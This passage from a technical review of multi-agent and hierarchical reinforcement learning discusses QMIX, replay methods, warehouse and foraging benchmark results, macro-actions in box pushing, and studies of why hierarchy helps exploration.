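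The defenders have an easier task than the lever-pullers because each can see where everyone is standing, so they can often work out who should guard whom without a message. That may be one reason h-Comm improved the miss rate by only 5 points. Unlike independent learning, h-Comm also requires the defenders to keep communicating during play.

h-Qmix instead trains the high-level policies with QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) introduced. Small networks set the weights of its mixing network, the part that combines the agents' values, according to the state of the game. The weights can't be negative, which ensures that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. If each defender picks its own highest-valued goal, the combination therefore also has the highest value for the team.

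Rashid and colleagues explain that, because of this constraint, QMIX can't exactly represent any task in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. Suppose two defenders can each guard opponent X or opponent Y, and the team earns 1 if they guard different opponents and 0 if they guard the same one. If the first defender values X at least as highly as Y, QMIX must assign (X, X) a value at least as high as that of (Y, X), although the true values are 0 and 1. If the first defender prefers Y, the same error arises with (Y, Y) and (X, Y).

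QMIX can still choose well in such a task if something favours one way of dividing the work. For example, if each defender is nearer to a different opponent, QMIX can give the highest value to both defenders guarding their nearest opponents. This would fit how Tang and colleagues saw their h-Qmix team play, which was cautiously and mostly with one-to-one marking. The h-Comm team was more aggressive, switching targets quickly and often sending several defenders to the same opponent, which could leave another one free. Both styles produced the same miss rate, so the team had more than one good way to coordinate.

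### More examples from each goal

Choosing goals instead of actions leaves the high level with fewer examples to learn from, since a 15-step goal produces only one high-level transition. Tang and colleagues address this with Augmented Concurrent Experience Replay (ACER), which makes two changes to the replay buffer.

The first change adds sub-transitions. If a defender chooses goal g at step t and pursues it for τ steps, ACER can store a record for every step along the way:

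(oₜ₊ₖ, g, Rₜ₊ₖ, τ − k, oₜ₊τ), for k = 0, 1, …, τ − 1

Here o is the defender's observation and Rₜ₊ₖ is the reward from step t + k until the goal ends. A 15-step goal can therefore supply 15 examples. Suppose the goal brings no reward and the best next goal is worth 0.4. With the high-level discount factor of 0.95, the full transition has a target of 0.95¹⁵ × 0.4, or 0.19. The sub-transition that starts ten steps later has five steps left, so its target is 0.95⁵ × 0.4, or 0.31. From this sub-transition, the defender learns how much the same goal is worth when it is closer to ending.

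These extra records don't exactly match a fresh choice of goal. A defender that chose the goal afresh at the tenth step could pursue it for another 15 steps, whereas the record covers only the remaining five. The records also fill the buffer quickly. If every goal took up 15 places, a buffer of 20,000 would hold only about 1,300 goals, and Tang and colleagues suggest storing only some of the sub-transitions. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan used the same basic idea before deep learning, updating the values of all the states that a robot visited during a subtask.

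The second change, from Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues' *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2017), makes all the agents train on the same moments. In their example, two agents are rewarded if both choose the first action or both choose the second. If each draws its own sample from the past, one may train mostly on successes with the first action and the other mostly on successes with the second. They then learn to choose different actions and get no reward. Drawing the same moments makes them more likely to learn the same action. The agents only have to agree on a random seed before training begins, and can otherwise learn separately.

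ACER improved both types of team in the basketball test. The first version of the paper gives results for synchronous play, in which all the defenders choose new goals together, and asynchronous play, in which they may choose at different times:

| Team | Misses, synchronous | Misses, asynchronous | Blocks, synchronous | Blocks, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical independent learners | 50% | 48% | 27% | 24% |
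| The same with ACER | 55% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| h-Comm | 55% | 53% | 34% | 30% |
| h-Comm with ACER | 58% | 54% | 37% | 31% |

With ACER, the independent learners matched h-Comm in synchronous play without any communication. They may have lacked useful training examples as much as information about one another. But Tang and colleagues did not test ACER's two changes separately, so the improvement could have come from the additional examples, which would also help a lone learner, or from training on the same moments, which is specific to teams.

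Omidshafiei and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question, because they mainly test the effect of hysteretic learning, which gives less weight to bad outcomes. In one task, two agents earned a reward of 1 only if they caught a moving target at the same moment. On an 8 × 8 grid, ordinary independent learners scored 0.05 on average and hysteretic ones 0.76. Neither kind used temporal abstraction, so teams can sometimes learn without it from a reward that comes only at the end, at least on a grid small enough for them to catch the target by chance.

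### Choosing goals together or separately

Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference in timing with two agents that choose goals at the same time and pursue them for τ₁ and τ₂ steps. τ₁ and τ₂ are always equal if termination is synchronous.

Suppose instead that termination is asynchronous, and that the first agent finishes its goal after six steps and the second after ten. The first agent then chooses a new goal at step 6. If that goal lasts eight steps, its first four overlap with the second agent's old goal and its last four with the second agent's next one. The first agent records a single result for all eight steps, so if the result is poor, it can't tell from that result which of the second agent's goals was responsible.

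In the synchronous basketball test, all three defenders keep their goals for 15 steps or until the opponents pass, then choose again. In the asynchronous version, a defender can also choose again as soon as it reaches the good defence area while running to an opponent, or leaves the area while guarding one. The extra choices give it more freedom to react, but its teammates have to adapt to changes at irregular times.

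Asynchronous teams did slightly worse. They forced misses at a rate 2 to 4 percentage points lower, and their block rates were 3 to 6 percentage points lower. Any one of the differences in misses could be luck, but all four comparisons went the same way. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of timing, because asynchronous defenders had more chances to choose a goal. Both versions let defenders react to a pass, so neither shows what would happen if they had to ignore one.

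h-Qmix has no asynchronous result, because its mixing network needs a goal from every defender at the same moment. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *ToMacVF*, have since adapted this kind of method to goals that end at different times.

Agents that share their current goals also face a trade-off between adapting quickly and being predictable to one another. *Multi-agent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Termination* (Han, Böhmer and colleagues, 2019) studied this trade-off in agents that told one another which goal they were pursuing. In one test, a new passenger appeared while taxis were already on their way to others. Taxis that had to finish their current goals took 6.9 steps on average to change course. Those that could switch at any time took 1.2 steps, but they changed goals so often that their announcements did little to help predict what they would do next.

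Han and colleagues' solution was to let an agent drop its goal at any time but penalize it slightly for doing so. Taxis with this penalty reacted in 1.6 steps and changed goals less than half as often as those that could switch freely. The basketball defenders did not announce their goals, so switching did less harm, but changing targets too often could still mislead a teammate watching their movements.

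## Warehouse and foraging tasks: standard benchmarks and macro-actions

Tang and colleagues designed the trash-collection tasks themselves and tried only a few flat learners on them, so the failure could be specific to their setup. Papoudakis and colleagues tested more broadly, running nine flat algorithms on two public sets of tasks with rare rewards, Level-Based Foraging and the Multi-Robot Warehouse. In the warehouse, independent Q-learners delivered almost nothing, but independent PPO learners delivered about 20 to 32 shelves per episode.

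### Two tasks with rare rewards

In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food. Each agent and food item has a level, and agents beside an item can load it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. For example, a level-1 agent and a level-2 agent can load a level-3 item if both choose the load action at the same step. In some versions, every item needs the whole team. The rewards for all the food in an episode add up to 1.

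In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, a robot can turn left, turn right, move forward, or load or unload a shelf. It sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. The number of shelves requested at a time normally equals the number of robots. The team earns a reward of 1 only when a robot brings a requested shelf to the goal at the bottom of the map. The robot must then find an empty place for that shelf before it can carry another. An episode lasts 500 steps, and the "tiny" map measures 11 × 11 squares.

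The benchmark includes Q-learning and actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates future reward. Advantage actor-critic, or A2C, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic estimated. PPO limits the size of each policy change, which lets it reuse a batch of experience several times. Both are on-policy methods, which train on experience from the current policies and then discard it. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can also learn from old experience in a replay buffer.

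Each method in the table has an independent version and one with centralised training:

| Task | Q-learning, independent | QMIX | A2C, independent | A2C, central critic | PPO, independent | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8 × 8, two agents, all food needs both | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10, three agents | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
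| Foraging, 15 × 15, three agents | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Warehouse, tiny, two robots | 0.28 | 0.14 | 8.18 | 8.38 | 20.22 | 21.16 |
| Warehouse, tiny, four robots | 0.72 | 0.30 | 26.34 | 32.50 | 31.82 | 49.42 |
| Warehouse, small, four robots | 0.14 | 0.06 | 6.54 | 10.30 | 19.78 | 27.00 |

These are averages over five training runs, taken at the point in training where each algorithm did best. The A2C and PPO teams trained for 20 million steps on foraging and 40 million in the warehouse, ten times as many as the Q-learning teams. Papoudakis and colleagues considered this fair because on-policy methods can't reuse old experience.

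### Independence or Q-learning?

Comparing the paired columns separates the two explanations. In the warehouse, a central critic raised the scores of A2C and PPO by 2 to 57 per cent. Replacing independent Q-learning with independent PPO multiplied scores by 44 to 141, although PPO also had the extra experience. Centralised training did not help Q-learning, since QMIX scored lower than the independent Q-learners on all three maps.

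The central critic helped most with four robots. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots can block one another in the narrow passages, which two robots rarely do. This is a disadvantage of independent learning, but it appears only in teams that have already learned to deliver shelves.

The foraging results also suggest that rare rewards hinder learning more than the need for a partner does. On the 8 × 8 map, two independent Q-learners collected all the food even though both had to load every item. On 15 × 15 maps, not every item needed the whole team, but the independent Q-learners scored only 0.17 to 0.54. But when three or more agents had to load every item together, none of the nine algorithms learned. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the odds of a first success fall quickly when every team member has to succeed at once.

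Centralised training does not reliably prevent convergence to bad equilibria either. In the penalty game with k at −25 or lower, all nine algorithms converged to the safe payoff.

The contrast between PPO and Q-learning still has several possible causes. The Q-learners had less experience, used a replay buffer containing their teammates' old behaviour, and explored differently. More experience alone is not enough, since COMA, an on-policy method with a central critic, also trained for 40 million steps in the warehouse but never scored above 1.16. Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's estimates of each agent's contribution were very noisy.

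The agents in each of these teams shared network weights, so they were not fully separate. Sharing weights usually raised scores, especially where rewards were rarer, probably because every agent's experience trained the same network.

### Harder tasks with equal budgets

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained every algorithm for 10 million steps on foraging and 40 million in the warehouse. They also made the tasks harder by using foraging maps of up to 30 × 30 squares and requesting only half as many shelves at a time as there were robots in the warehouse.

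QMIX still scored at most 0.01 in the warehouse, while MAPPO scored between 2.91 and 17.10. On the three largest foraging maps, A2C with a central critic scored 0.52 to 0.78, while QMIX scored at most 0.06. A lack of steps therefore can't fully explain QMIX's poor results, although QMIX ran with default settings that may not have suited these tasks.

QPLEX, another Q-learning method with centralised training, averaged 11.73 with four robots on the tiny map, but its results varied greatly between runs. That average contradicts the suggestion in the earlier benchmark that methods of this type need frequent rewards. The 2025 benchmark left out independent Q-learning and independent PPO, so it can't show whether they would benefit from equal budgets.

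It did include four methods that add some form of intrinsic motivation to an existing algorithm. CDS encourages agents to behave differently while sharing useful experience, and EOI encourages each agent to develop individual behaviour. EMC rewards curiosity, and MASER generates subgoals. The table gives the score of the underlying algorithm first, then the score with the addition:

| Method | Underlying algorithm | Tiny, two robots | Tiny, four robots | Small, four robots |
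|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDS | QPLEX | 0.61 → 4.00 | 11.73 → 27.37 | 0.94 → 4.11 |
| EOI | A2C with a central critic | 2.25 → 6.58 | 6.87 → 12.09 | 1.38 → 0.17 |
| EMC | QPLEX | 0.61 → 1.66 | 11.73 → 0.00 | 0.94 → 0.05 |
| MASER | QMIX | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Only CDS improved the average on all three maps. On an 8 × 8 foraging task with three agents, all four methods scored zero, while plain QMIX scored 0.94. The settings came from each method's original paper, so more tuning might have helped. EMC took an average of 19 days to train in the warehouse, compared with nine hours for A2C with a central critic.

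In their analysis of the 2025 results, Papadopoulos and colleagues say MASER and EMC failed because both methods use Q-values to guide exploration. When agents rarely receive a reward, those values hold little information about the task, so MASER's subgoals can send agents to irrelevant places. Subgoals therefore don't solve sparse rewards if the method needs those rewards to choose them. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the trash-collecting robots' goals by hand.

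### Why studies disagree about independent PPO

A small warehouse study from December 2025 reached the opposite ranking. Allman, Thang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation*, reported these scores for two robots on the tiny map:

| Algorithm | Training steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX, tuned | 20 million | 3.25 |
| Independent PPO, "advanced" version | 5 million | 0.38 |
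| Independent PPO, plain version | 20 million | 0.13 |
| Random actions | none | 0.05 |

The newer study concludes that QMIX is much better than independent learning. But in the earlier benchmark, independent PPO scored 20.22 on the same map size, over six times the newer study's QMIX score. The rankings differ mainly because PPO did so badly in the newer study.

Training time probably explains part of this. The advanced version trained for 5 million steps, while Papoudakis and colleagues used 40 million. But the plain version trained for 20 million steps and still scored only 0.13, so tuning is likely to matter too. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned their settings in the warehouse before their final tests. Allman and colleagues list their QMIX settings in detail but do not explain what made the better PPO version "advanced".

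A difference in rewards is a less likely cause. Both studies used a shared team reward for deliveries, although they used different releases of the warehouse software. Allman and colleagues' paper is a student course project and reports no repeated runs or error bars, so it is weak evidence against independent PPO. A fair comparison would give both algorithms equal training time and tuning effort.

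The study's findings about exploration are more useful. With default settings, the teams learned nothing in 2 million steps. QMIX began to work after several changes, including a larger replay buffer and a slower reduction in random actions, over 5 million steps instead of 50,000.

This matters partly because robots that act at random rarely deliver a shelf. Their score of 0.05 per episode means about one delivery in 20 episodes, or 10,000 steps if each episode has the standard 500. Even if they acted at random throughout the default exploration schedule, they would make only about five deliveries, compared with about 500 over 5 million steps.

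By the same calculation, 4 million random steps would contain about 400 deliveries. The independent Q-learners in the earlier benchmark may therefore have found the reward many times without learning to repeat it. This failure is different from never finding a reward or settling on a poor equilibrium. Better training can help, as the five-network method EMAX did for independent DQNs in the warehouse.

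### A model for actions of different lengths

Macro-actions are another way to make these long tasks easier. *Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs* (Christopher Amato, George Konidaris and Leslie Kaelbling, 2014) presents a formal model for teams that use them. The model starts from a Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a team with a shared reward and private observations, and replaces each agent's primitive actions with macro-actions.

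A macro-action m has a policy πₘ, an initiation set Iₘ that specifies when the agent may start m, and a stopping rule βₘ that gives the probability that m ends after each step.

In the basic version, all three depend only on what the agent itself has observed and done. A robot can therefore walk to a waypoint without input from the other robots, and needs to coordinate only when it chooses where to go next. Its high-level policy chooses based on the robot's earlier macro-actions and what the robot observed as each one ended.

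Because macro-actions end at different times, a planner has to keep track of who is still busy. Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, write out the calculation for two agents. Suppose agent 1's macro-action has a 25 per cent chance of ending at the next step and agent 2's has a 10 per cent chance. Then the possibilities are:

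| What ends | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both macro-actions | 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 | Both agents choose again |
| Only agent 1's | 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225 | Agent 1 chooses and agent 2 continues |
| Only agent 2's | 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 | Agent 2 chooses and agent 1 continues |
| Neither | 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 | Both continue |

The value of the team's plan is the reward for the current step plus the average value of these four continuations, weighted by their probabilities. The planner repeats this calculation for every step until the task ends.

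Adding the primitive actions to the set of macro-actions guarantees that the best plan is available, but it makes planning at least as hard as in the original problem.

The 2014 experiments tested the model on planning, where the algorithm already knows how the environment works. In one problem, two agents on a 3 × 3 grid could not see each other and earned a reward only while they were together in either of two corners. Their macro-actions were to go to one corner or the other. Over 100 steps, the macro-action planner reached a value of 94.4 in 133 seconds. A leading planner of the same type that used primitive actions reached 92.1 in 3,084 seconds, although on a different computer.

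In a second problem, two robots had to clear boxes from their path, including one that neither could move alone. A macro-action planner handled a version with 50 million states, while one of the primitive-action planners ran out of memory on any grid larger than 4 × 4. Since planners don't have to discover rewards or adapt to teammates that are learning, these gains must come from having fewer decisions to consider. Learners could benefit in the same way, besides finding rewards more easily.

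*Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this model, on the grounds that learning with one-step actions is intractable in many long tasks.

### Storing experience when robots finish at different times

Learning with macro-actions requires deciding what counts as one piece of experience. *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Hoffman and Amato, 2020) presents one method for independent learners and another for a central learner.

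For example, suppose that robot 1 spends four steps fetching a tool and then two returning. Robot 2 spends two steps searching and then four carrying. The team loses 5 points at step 2, gains 10 at step 4 and receives nothing at the other steps:

| Time steps | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Fetch | Search, which ends | −5 |
| 3–4 | Fetch, which ends | Carry | 10 |
| 5–6 | Return, which ends | Carry, which ends | 0 |

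An independent learner adds up the team's rewards over each of its own macro-actions. Ignoring discounting, robot 1 records 5 for Fetch and 0 for Return, while robot 2 records −5 for Search and 10 for Carry. The replay buffer contains an entry for every time step. Before training, the method samples the same stretch of time for all robots and removes the entries from the middle of each macro-action, which Xiao and colleagues call "squeezing". This leaves robot 1 with two examples from these six steps. The ACER buffer in the basketball study instead kept some of these intermediate entries as extra examples.

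Robot 1 doesn't record that the loss came while its partner was searching and the gain came while its partner was carrying. A central learner can separate the loss from the gain because it starts a new joint record whenever any robot finishes a macro-action. It records −5 for Fetch with Search, 10 for Fetch with Carry, and 0 for Return with Carry.

The central learner must also account for which robots are still busy when it estimates future reward. After step 2, robot 1 is still fetching. Suppose the learner's estimates are 4 for Fetch with Carry and 9 for Return with Carry. An ordinary Q-learning target would use 9, even though robot 1 can't start returning yet. Xiao and colleagues restrict the choice to joint actions in which unfinished macro-actions continue, so the target uses 4. This restriction made little difference in a 4 × 4 box-pushing task, where macro-actions are short and often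 end together, but it clearly improved learning on a 30 × 30 grid.

### Box pushing with and without macro-actions

The box-pushing task has rare rewards and a risky joint action. Two robots earn 100 for pushing a big box to the goal, which takes both of them, or 10 for each small box that one robot pushes there. They lose 5 when a robot pushes the big box alone or hits the boundary, and 0.1 at every step. The primitive actions are moving forward, turning left, turning right and staying. The macro-actions include walking to a small box, walking to the big box, and pushing until something stops the robot.

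In the 2020 experiments, which averaged results over 40 runs, independent Q-learners with macro-actions learned to push the big box together and came close to the best possible return, even on a 30 × 30 grid. Learners with primitive actions settled for small boxes on some grids and learned nothing on larger ones. Poor equilibria and rare rewards produce the same two failures elsewhere.

Macro-actions may not be the only reason these learners succeeded, because they also used hysteretic updates, which give less weight to bad outcomes. That matters here because a robot that goes to the big box alone causes a penalty. If its partner joins it with probability p, the expected reward is 100p − 5(1 − p), ignoring the time taken. This exceeds the reward of 10 for a small box only if p is above one in seven. A partner choosing at random among six macro-actions has only a 1 in 36 chance that its next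 two choices will be to go to the big box and then push.

Xiao, Tan and Amato (2022), in *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a different kind of learner on the same task. They compared independent and fully centralised actor-critic teams, each with and without macro-actions:

| | Primitive actions | Macro-actions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Kept moving around | Pushed two small boxes |
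| Centralised | Kept moving around | Pushed the big box together |

This comparison separates the two causes of failure better than the trash-collection experiment does. Centralised training alone did not help, because the robots still had to find a reward one step at a time. Macro-actions let the independent team earn rewards, but the team settled on the safe joint behaviour. Xiao and colleagues explain that an independent robot's critic can't easily attribute a penalty to the partner robot that caused it. Only the team with both macro-actions and centralised training learned to push the big box.

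The independent Q-learners of 2020 had managed without centralised training. A direct comparison in 2022 confirmed that Q-learning needed much less experience than the actor-critic methods on this task. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the replay buffer, and add that independent actor-critic robots rarely choose the big box at the same time because they sample their actions from learned probabilities. The hysteretic updates may also have helped by reducing the effect of the penalties.

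### Kitchens and tool rooms

Independent learning worked well with macro-actions when teammates could divide the job. In a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, three agents had to prepare and deliver a salad without knowing the recipe. Their macro-actions included fetching an ingredient, chopping it and going to a cutting board. Independent learners using macro-actions learned the task well, while teams using primitive actions, whether independent or centralised, made some progress but performed poorly.

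Here the fully centralised macro-action team learned more slowly than the independent one. Three agents with 15 macro-actions each have 3,375 joint choices, and much of the information about teammates was unnecessary because one agent could chop while another fetched a plate.

Independent learning did worst in the warehouse tool-delivery task. A robot arm finds tools and hands them to mobile robots, which carry them to people working elsewhere. The arm must learn which tool each person will need next, but it finds out whether it chose correctly only after a mobile robot delivers the tool. In the 2020 version, with one person and two mobile robots, a centralised Q-learner came close to the best possible return and beat the independent learners. Both methods used macro-actions, so the experiment does not show how primitive-action learners would have done.

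The 2022 version added more people and robots. Independent Q-learners got stuck on a policy in which the arm kept waiting to avoid penalties. Independent actor-critic learners escaped this policy but still did worse than most of the teams with centralised training. In box pushing, by contrast, the independent Q-learners had done better than the independent actor-critic learners.

The most successful method, Mac-IAICC, gives each robot its own critic, which uses information from the whole team during training but measures reward over that robot's own macro-action. In the earlier example, it would credit Fetch with all four steps, for a total of 5. A simpler method used one critic for all the robots and ended each record whenever any robot finished, so it could credit Fetch with the −5 or the 10 alone. That method did well in the smallest warehouse but did worse in larger ones, where the robots'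 macro-actions overlapped in more complicated ways. After training with Mac-IAICC, each robot acts on its own observations. Xiao and colleagues ran the resulting policies on a real robot arm and two mobile robots.

An earlier method, described in *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022), also used centralised training to improve separate policies. Each robot keeps its own Q-network but uses a centralised one when it updates its estimates. In box pushing and in tool delivery with one person, this method learned faster or reached a much higher return than purely independent macro-action learning.

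The macro-actions contain knowledge that the flat learners lack, which weakens the comparisons with primitive actions. The trash-collection study has the same weakness. In box pushing, a robot sees only the square in front of it, but the macro-action for the big box takes it to that box from anywhere on the grid. A robot with primitive actions has to search for the box, seeing one square at a time.

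None of these macro-action experiments used Level-Based Foraging or the Multi-Robot Warehouse, and the same problem would arise there. A macro-action that sent a warehouse robot to the nearest requested shelf would require the location of a shelf that is usually outside the robot's 3 × 3 view.

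## Simulated ant robots: which part of a hierarchy does the work

In the box-pushing and trash-collection experiments, longer decisions came with other advantages, such as built-in knowledge of which places mattered. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum and colleagues (2019) tried to separate such benefits in tasks with one learner. They found that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration, and that a flat agent could get most of the rest from a small change to its training.

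### Four possible benefits

A high-level decision usually lasts longer than a primitive action, and it also tends to be more meaningful. "Go to that corner" says more about what will happen next than a force applied at one joint. Either property could help an agent explore, or help it learn from experience it already has, which gives four hypotheses:

| | Helps training | Helps exploration |
|---|---|---|
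| Decisions last longer | H1: an episode contains fewer decisions, so rewards spread back faster | H2: the agent keeps to one course and gets further |
| Decisions are more meaningful | H3: a change of position predicts future reward better than a joint force does | H4: trying random positions is more useful than trying random joint forces |

A random walk illustrates H2. A robot that steps left or right at random typically ends up about 10 squares from its starting point after 100 steps. If it instead picks a random direction every ten steps and keeps to it, the typical distance rises to about 32 squares.

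The tests used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, which moves by applying forces at its joints. In AntMaze it walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor, and in AntPush it must push an obstacle out of the way to reach its goal. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze it pushes a small block to a target.

The best hierarchical method, HIRO, chose a new goal every 10 steps. Each goal was a position relative to the ant, and the low-level policy received a higher intrinsic reward the closer the ant came to that position. Every method trained for 10 million steps in each of five runs. HIRO and two other hierarchical methods performed well, while flat agents made almost no progress.

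### Changing the time scales separately

The length of a goal sets how many steps each high-level training example covers and how long the ant pursues a goal while exploring to collect experience. Nachum and colleagues gave HIRO a separate setting for each and varied them one at a time.

In AntMaze and AntPush, the hierarchy needed training examples longer than one step to solve the task adequately. Lengthening them further did not consistently improve results. Pursuing goals for longer during exploration tended to help in three of the tasks but made no difference in AntMaze.

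Even when the ant chose a new goal at every step, it often made noticeable progress, unlike the flat agents. Longer-lasting decisions therefore explain only part of the hierarchy's advantage.

### A flat agent with the hierarchy's experience

In the second test, Nachum and colleagues examined whether high-level actions make learning easier once an agent has good experience. They trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. The shadow agent chose joint forces one step at a time, but 30 per cent of its training data came from HIRO and the rest from its own attempts. If learning about positions were much easier than learning about joint forces, the shadow agent should have fallen well behind HIRO.

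It performed about as well as the hierarchy in three tasks and slightly worse in AntMaze, provided that it trained on multi-step returns. An ordinary Q-learning update uses one observed reward and then relies on an estimate. An n-step return uses n observed rewards first:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ maxₐ Q(sₙ, a)

Nachum and colleagues used a variant that adds up the rewards without discounting them, and three steps worked best. In the twelve-step can delivery, a three-step return would carry the reward back three steps per delivery instead of one. The reward would then reach the robot's first step on the fourth delivery, and the four-decision hierarchy also needs four deliveries.

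Flat agents that used multi-step returns without the hierarchy's experience still made almost no progress, so the shadow agent's success suggests that the hierarchy helped mainly through the experience it collected.

Experience replay also complicates multi-step returns. *SEAR* (2026) explains that the actions in a replay buffer, and therefore the rewards, differ from those the current policy would produce. A longer return includes more of these old actions. In a team it would also include more of the teammates' old actions, so three steps might not be the best choice for two robots that are both learning.

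### Exploring in long stretches without a hierarchy

If good experience is what matters, a flat agent that explores better should be able to collect it on its own. Nachum and colleagues tried two exploration methods for flat agents, both with three-step returns.

Explore and Exploit trains two flat policies. One learns to maximise the task's reward and the other learns to reach randomly generated positions. At regular intervals, the algorithm gives control of the ant to the task policy with probability 0.8 or to the position-reaching policy with probability 0.2. No high-level policy learns which positions are worth visiting.

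Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies on the task's reward, without using goals, and picks one at random to control the ant for each stretch of steps. Because the policies differ, the ant tries several ways of behaving, and it keeps to each long enough to cover some distance.

Each method performed about as well as the hierarchy in three of the four tasks. Explore and Exploit fell short in AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble fell short in AntPush. Switching control at every step was almost always worse than switching less often, which is good evidence for H2 because these agents had no hierarchy. The success of Explore and Exploit also supports H4, since the method explored by trying to reach positions.

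However, both methods still used separate networks for separate policies, as hierarchical agents do. When Nachum and colleagues merged these into one network with several outputs, performance was consistently worse. Explore and Exploit also relied on the researchers' choice of positions as goals, much as the trash-collecting robots relied on a list of cans and bins.

More recent work on robot arms supports the case for long stretches. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), a flat policy chooses a short sequence of actions at once. Early in training, the arm paused less and reached a wider range of positions than with a comparable method that did not group its actions. The paper attributes the faster learning to this more coherent movement, but the measurements show only that the two occurred together.

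Nachum and colleagues concluded that the hierarchical methods they tested mostly failed to make training easier, but they did not rule out that a hierarchy could do so. Researchers are still working on this. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a hierarchy can shorten the decision horizon and aggregate data, but only if it learns suitable high-level actions.

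### Doorways that slow a learner down

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, using a much simpler task. Their agent moved through a grid of four rooms joined by four doorways. It started in the upper-left room and received a reward of 1 for reaching a square in the lower-right room. Its options took it to the doorways.

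In the first experiment, three agents used ordinary Q-learning for 20 episodes. The first then continued as before. The second used experience replay to learn four doorway options, and the third used the same number of replay updates to improve its Q-values without options. Both agents with replay improved sharply and by the same amount. Jong and colleagues suggest that many earlier studies of options may have demonstrated the value of replay rather than of options. Replay can't explain the ant results, because the flat ants used it too.

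In another experiment, an agent that had perfect doorway options from the start, along with its four primitive actions, learned more slowly than an agent with no options. The goal was at least five steps from any doorway, and any option chosen on the way took the agent back to a doorway. If a random choice is equally likely to be an option or a primitive action, the chance of five primitive actions in a row is only one in 32, and those actions must also go in the right direction.

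The same options helped when they became available only after 20 episodes, or when the agent could not use them in the goal room. Learning was also fast when the agent used only options outside the goal room and only primitive actions inside it. The trash-collecting robots have a similar restriction, because their high-level policy can't choose single moves, so random high-level choices never compete with single moves.

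When every Q-value started optimistically high, agents with and without options learned equally fast, even when one option led straight to the goal. An agent with high initial values tries each action until experience lowers its estimate, so it explores systematically instead of wandering. A hierarchy's advantage therefore depends on how well an agent without one explores.

### Why skills help exploration more than training

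*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) defines two measures of difficulty for a single agent that must reach a goal in a deterministic world. The difficulty of learning from experience is the number of available actions multiplied by the average length of the shortest solution. The difficulty of exploration is the average of −log q, where q is the chance that random choices solve the task.

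Suppose that a trash-collecting robot keeps its seven primitive actions and gains four reliable skills, one for going to each can and bin. If only one exact sequence counts as a delivery, the measures change as follows:

| | Actions available | Decisions needed | Learning difficulty | Chance of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions only | 7 | 12 | 84 | 1 in 13.8 billion |
| Four skills added | 11 | 4 | 44 | 1 in 14,641 |

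Learning difficulty falls by about half, while the chance of success rises by a factor of about 945,000. The comparison is idealised because it leaves out the training needed to learn the skills and the many other routes to a delivery.

Skills can also make both problems harder, because each one adds an action to choose from. If the robot gained a fixed sequence such as "right, right, up" that never shortened its route, its learning difficulty would rise from 84 to 96. Li and colleagues prove that, in some environments, adding such sequences increases each measure. They are more rigid than the macro-actions in the box-pushing experiments, which responded to what the robot observed.

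To check the measures, the researchers ran four learning algorithms on two grid worlds, a sliding puzzle, and a small Rubik's cube, each with 32 different sets of actions. Together, the two measures were good predictors of how much experience the algorithms needed.

### From one learner to a team

When a team never finds its reward, these results suggest that exploring in longer stretches and learning from multi-step returns are simple changes to try before building a hierarchy. Tang and colleagues do not report trying either with their non-hierarchical trash-collecting robots. They tried prioritised replay and a count-based bonus, neither of which makes a robot keep to one course.

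The benefit of longer stretches is less clear in the trash room. In an 11 × 11 grid, a randomly chosen square has at most a 2 in 121 chance of holding one of the two cans, while a random choice from the hand-written list of six goals has a 2 in 6 chance of being a can. Reaching random positions was useful for an ant whose task was mostly to get somewhere, but a robot that has to pick things up may need more specific goals. In Switching Ensemble, all five policies learn from the task's reward, so they would have little to learn from before the first delivery.

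The ant tests also can't show whether a hierarchy helps agents coordinate, because no teammate was learning. Good experience shows a single agent which actions lead to the reward, but in a team, the value of an action depends on the partner. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this difficulty with the climbing game.

A version of the shadow test for that game shows why good experience may not be enough. If 30 per cent of each player's data came from an expert pair that always chooses (A, A) and the rest from random play, the row player would value A at 3.42 and C at 3.67, so it would still start with C. The column player would start with A because it would value C at only 1.67. Their first payoff would be 0, and what happened next would depend on which player adapted first.

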